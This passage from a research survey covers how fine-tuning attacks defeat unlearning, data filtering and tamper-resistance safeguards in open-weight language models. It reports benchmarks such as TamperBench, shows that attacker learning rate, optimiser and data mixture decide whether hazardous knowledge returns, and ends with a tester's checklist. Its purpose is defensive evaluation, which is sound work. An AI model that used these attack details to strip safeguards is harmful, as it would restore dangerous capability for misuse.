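TAR's rate was already 42.6% after five passes in the same test. The attacker's learning rate mattered as much as the number of passes. Multiplying it by ten raised BECON's rate after the shorter attack from 1.0% to 47.9%. Longer steps defeated model B in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

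They also added BECON to NPO and tried to restore WMDP biology knowledge to Zephyr-7B. After three passes, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with BECON. When the attacker used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. These attacks are far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What the methods cost

Filtering adds little computing if the developer is going to pretrain a model anyway. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.8% as much computing as training the model. But if the developer finds a new dangerous subject later, both filtering and SGTM require another pretraining run. REX, gradient sealing and BECON avoid this by starting from a finished model. REX's relocation stage for biology used about 270 million tokens on Qwen3.5, and BECON's curvature terms need only two extra gradient calculations per update.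 TAR has to simulate an attack each time, and O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate.

In the published tests, filtering reduces general ability the least. BECON lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%, and the immunised model learned mathematics less well in later fine-tuning. REX lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Much of that loss was in biology and health subjects, and Jin and colleagues regard this as a side effect of removing hazardous biology knowledge.

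For a medical researcher, that side effect may be the main drawback. Knowledge about viruses helps people make vaccines as well as weapons, and removing it from a model prevents both uses. SGTM and REX partly solve this by letting the developer keep the complete model for trusted users and release the reduced one. With REX, the complete Qwen3.5 still answered 80.8% of the biology questions after RMU. SGTM's usual settings are less suitable because the model had learned biology very inefficiently even before deletion. Shilov and colleagues found looser settings with which the model learned much more biology but retained somewhat more of it after deletion.

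A filtered model can also serve trusted users if the provider puts the missing documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for models that stay on the provider's servers, where it can control who uses the documents. Slowing relearning could in principle preserve more useful knowledge than filtering, because a developer can target harmful answers and leave the underlying facts in the model, but an attacker could then still reach those facts.

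### Relearning as a cost

A model trained on filtered text can still learn the missing subject later. The same network would have learned these facts from the unfiltered text during pretraining, and fine-tuning on that text can continue where pretraining left off. The filtered model also has a head start over a new one, because it already knows the language and much of the surrounding science. In the small experiment with invented authors, a model that had never encountered them could reproduce most of the answers after only five passes.

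As with other safeguards on open-weight models, the protection therefore depends on how difficult relearning is, including how much it requires in computing, suitable data and the expertise to use them. Computing is the cheapest of these. In *Deep Ignorance*, each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used less than a thousandth as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at very little extra cost.

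Data may be a more serious obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than its fairly harmless substitute. Methods that keep the knowledge out force an attacker to obtain such data, while methods that only slow relearning add training steps, and a higher learning rate can cancel much of that delay. This is a good reason to prefer filtering the training data when the capability consists of factual knowledge and the developer has the choice. The size of the advantage is uncertain because researchers don't yet know how much effort it would take to build a useful harmful dataset or how well a cheaper one would work.

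## Testing whether a constraint holds

How long a safeguard delays relearning depends on the attacker's data and settings, so a developer can measure the delay only by seriously attacking the model. A robot's speed limit needs a different test. The table gives a suitable test for each of the four meanings of "hold".

| When the constraint must hold | What counts as one trial | What to report |
|---|---|---|
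| On average, after training | A test episode or prompt | The average cost and its margin of error, for every seed |
| Throughout training | A whole training run | How often, how far and for how long the run exceeded the limit |
| At every action | An episode under normal conditions | The number of violations, the number of episodes and the largest violation |
| After further training by others | An attack on the finished model | The worst result of many attacks, and how much ability the model kept |

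### Counting violations during training

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and ten successive training episodes cost 20, 40, 60, 45, 30, 24, 28, 22, 24 and 23. The last three average 23, so the policy would look safe in a table of final results, but half the episodes exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues also measure the average excess among the violating episodes, which is 15.6 here. The longest streak of violations is four episodes. The same violations spread across training would have the same rate and average excess, but a streak shows that the method was slow to correct itself. Similarly, Belouadah and colleagues measure how long a method takes to return to safety after a violation.

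Tomilin and colleagues combine frequency and size in one number. If C_t is the cost at time t and T is the length of the run, it is roughly

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,C_t-d).$$

The ten episodes give 78/250, or about 0.31, so the average excess over the whole run was 31% of the limit. When each C_t is an average over several episodes, this number can leave out violations in single episodes, so their rate is worth reporting too.

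In one CRAX task, a simulated humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods during training. All four met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. A PID-controlled multiplier had less cumulative violation than a plain multiplier on every task where either had any, which supports the case for damping. In two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, but unconstrained PPO also finished within it, so those tasks can't show which method enforces a limit best.

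Averages can also hide bad episodes and bad runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) looks separately at the 10% of episodes with the highest cost. In its navigation tasks, the cost in these episodes built up over much of the episode, not in one brief accident. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method with ten seeds and tests every seed on 1,000 episodes. It reports the largest violation in all 10,000 episodes and the share of safe episodes for the worst seed. If nine seeds are always safe and one is safe 80% of the time, the average is 98%, but a developer who trains once has a one-in-ten chance of getting the bad policy.

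Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds to see how many are enough. The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, the margin was smaller with three seeds than with 20 because the first three happened to agree, so a narrow margin from three runs is weak evidence that a result is reliable.

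Researchers should report violations alongside task performance, because an agent that does nothing rarely violates a constraint. In the hardest setting of *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, adding the visual danger signal lowered a simulated car's violation rate from 39.2% to 26.0%. But 28.6% of the episodes with the signal had zero constraint cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten seeds. Part of the drop in violations may therefore have come from the car hardly moving.

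### What a clean record proves

If each trial has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. For 300 clean trials the bound is 0.99%, so a chatbot that received a million requests of the same kind could still give about 10,000 harmful answers. A single violation in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. According to *R-BED* (2026), it takes 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

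The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble how people will use the system. Ten attempts at each of 30 prompts make 300 attempts, but if the model always treats the same prompt in the same way, they count as only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count trials in very different ways. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, whereas Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each. A reported rate of 0% cannot be interpreted without the number of trials, and it may not mean zero violations, since four in 1,000 trials also rounds to 0%.

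When the constraint must hold throughout training, each run counts as one trial, because successive episodes come from nearly the same policy. With ten runs and no violations, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that violate the limit is still 26%. Few researchers can do the 299 clean runs needed to lower that bound to 1%, so a proof with checkable assumptions, like that of LB-SGD, may be more useful here than a test.

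Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a clean test result should change beliefs about a model's harm rate. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and the model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts. This result is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.07, times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the odds change little. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 0.0014% and the lower rate is half of that. Kaur concludes that larger benchmarks are unsuitable for testing harms this rare.

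A test designed to provoke the failure can give much stronger evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack were equally likely to succeed against safe and unsafe models, its failure would be no evidence of safety.

### TamperBench

Fine-tuning attacks are tests of this kind. Researchers have tested their own defences with different attacks, data and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, apply one protocol to many models:

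1. Choose a model and one of nine kinds of tampering. Most of them are forms of fine-tuning, some on harmful data and some on harmless data.
2. Try 40 configurations of the attack, chosen by an automatic search.
3. Score the tampered model's answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.
4. Rule out every configuration that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth of its original value.
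5. Keep the most harmful result that remains.

The search matters because an attacker can try again after a failure. The limit on lost ability matters because fine-tuning can make a model much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that has lost this much ability probably can't give much help, even if it agrees to every request.

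The tests covered 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, and all of them scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size doesn't seem to help. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93 under an attack that gave 0.81 and 0.83 on smaller models from the same families. Some very small models scored lower, but they refused about as rarely as larger ones, and their scores were lower only because their answers were less specific and convincing.

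Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and published. Most had worst-case scores close to the undefended model's. CRL, for example, reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 without a defence. TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this loss was due to format, because the TAR model often failed to answer with a letter, but more lenient marking raised its score only to 0.24.

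After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. On a second scorer, the TAR model's average harmfulness under these attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The undefended model scored 0.85 on the main scorer, so scores from the two are not interchangeable.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of them, including Booster and CRL, scored within 0.04 of the undefended average under malicious attacks on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro scores fell below 0.1, yet the attacks still restored most of the harmfulness. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These results may understate what the defences can do, because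 Hossain and colleagues used the original papers' settings without adapting them to each model.

They therefore tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weaker fine-tuning attack with few steps and only 2% harmful data. Under that attack, tuned Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, both defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or more on every model, tuned or not. So a tuned defence may be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and can limit the steps and the data, but not to a developer who publishes the weights.

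TamperBench's published results cover safeguards that make a model refuse, but not models whose training data never contained the hazardous knowledge. StrongREJECT would be a poor measure for such models, because they might comply with a confident, detailed but wrong answer. Testing for missing knowledge requires questions with known answers, like those in WMDP.

### Letting the attacker train for longer

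An attacker can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

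Some defences were weaker than others. VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B at every point, and some of the other models became harmful only as they lost general ability. A test with a single stopping point could have missed both facts, so Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness against the number of training steps. The test stopped too early if doubling the attacker's budget still increases the harm.

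Testing with more compute won't reveal every weakness. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences aimed only at fine-tuning can also fail against simpler interventions.

### Attacks that would fail against anything

A safeguard can pass a test because the attack could not have succeeded. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They made a one-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then fine-tuned it on data that included those facts, measuring extraction strength before and after fine-tuning. At the learning rate they used to compare optimisers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered essentially nothing from any model. After unlearning with RMU, extraction strength stayed at 3.5%, and after NPO it rose only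 from 8.5% to 9.1%. With Adagrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, it rose to 59.7% after RMU and 20.8% after NPO.

RMU would look like the safest method if SGD were the only test, but Adagrad recovered the most from it. SGD's steps were probably too small to change much, because it needs a higher learning rate than the adaptive optimisers do. In a separate comparison, very low rates recovered hardly anything, but the highest rate damaged every model's general performance.

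The choice of data can mislead in the same way. After RMU, training for one pass on the retained facts left extraction strength at 3.9%, and one pass on the forgotten facts left it at 3.8%. One pass on both together raised it to 46.1%. Training on both also took more steps, so the mixture may not fully explain the increase. Chen and colleagues disregard any attack that recovers less than ten percentage points from every method, because it can't distinguish a good safeguard from a bad one.

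They also attacked a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. This comparison matters when the attacker's data contain the forgotten facts, because some of the apparent recovery is then new learning. The table shows extraction strength after increasing numbers of passes through the combined data. The last column shows results for a pruning method that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Passes | Never trained on the facts | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
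|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 46.1% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 93.6% | 40.4% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 36.5% | 99.9% | 82.0% | 75.2% |

After ten passes, even the model that had started without the facts could reproduce more than a third of the answers. The pruned model could reproduce twice as many, so pruning had left much of the knowledge in place, although after only one pass it would have looked nearly the same as the model that started without the facts. The RMU model started with the lowest extraction strength, below even that of the model without the facts, but the attack recovered the most from it.

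### Predicting robustness without an attack

Running many attacks is expensive, so Chen and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how well unlearning will last. An earlier proposal was the distance between the original and the unlearned weights. But distance doesn't show which weights changed. Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), compares the change with two maps of the model. Let W_ij be an original weight, and let f_j and r_j be the typical size of the activations that reach it on the forget set and the retain set. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is

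$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{f_j}{r_j},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{r_j}{f_j},\qquad \text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D),$$

where D contains the squared change of each weight. F is large for weights that matter mostly for the forget set, and R for weights that matter mostly for the retain set.

Suppose two weights have size 1. The first receives activations of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second receives 1 and 4. Then F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.94, changing only the second gives about −0.94, and changing both equally gives zero. If the first two changes were equally large, their distances would be the same.

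FRAG is based on the idea that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training data activate its input. If unlearning changes weights that ordinary text barely uses, later training on ordinary text will leave those changes intact. The argument is weaker when the attacker has the forgotten data, because those data activate the inputs to the same weights.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested FRAG against an attack with both kinds of data. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation for distance was −0.36. Without the pruned models, which Chen and colleagues built on the same principle as FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. They also added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model. The noise moved the weights almost as far as pruning did but removed little knowledge, and FRAG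 correctly gave it a far lower score than pruning.

FRAG mainly separates methods that change a few selected weights from those that change nearly all of them. It is much less useful for comparing methods within the second group. RMU's average rating was slightly better than NPO's, although the attack recovered about three times as much after RMU. FRAG takes 25 seconds on a small model, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack, so it could help a developer decide which candidates to attack first, but it does not replace the attack.

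The pruning method sets a weight to zero if it has a high F and a low R. It resisted relearning better than RMU even when Chen and colleagues compared models with similar general performance. At its usual setting, however, it reduced a combined measure of general performance from 0.59 to 0.41.

### Damage close to the removed subject

Broad tests can miss this kind of damage when it falls on a narrow subject. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) used a language model to write safe questions on topics close to WMDP's hazardous ones. After RMU had removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but accuracy on the neighbouring safe questions fell from 98% to 47%. Each domain had only 100 questions, but a drop of 51 points is too large to be chance. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions.

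Diamant and colleagues also found that testing with direct questions can rank methods wrongly. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, both reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to about 25%. The most successful of several attempts to extract the answers through prompts raised accuracy to 28% after RMU and 60% after SimNPO. RMU withstood prompting better than SimNPO but has a poor record against relearning, so resistance to one kind of attack is little evidence of resistance to another.

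### A checklist for further training

For a claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning, a tester should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. **Baseline.** Did the same attack succeed against the undefended model?
2. **Training budget.** Does the report state the number of examples, steps and hours of computing, and did the attack continue until more training stopped making the model more harmful?
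3. **Data.** Did the attacks use harmful, harmless and mixed data, including data the developer had not used to build the defence?
4. **Optimiser sweep.** Did the tester try several optimisers, learning rates and seeds, and report the worst result instead of the average?
5. **Held-out measure.** Did the final score come from questions that neither the attacker nor the developer had trained on, and, for removed knowledge, from facts that the attacker's data didn't reveal?
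6. **Loss of ability.** Did the tester measure general ability both before and after the attack, as well as safe knowledge close to the removed subject?
7. **A model that never had the capability.** After the same fine-tuning, was the defended model no better at the harmful task than a comparable model that had started without the capability?
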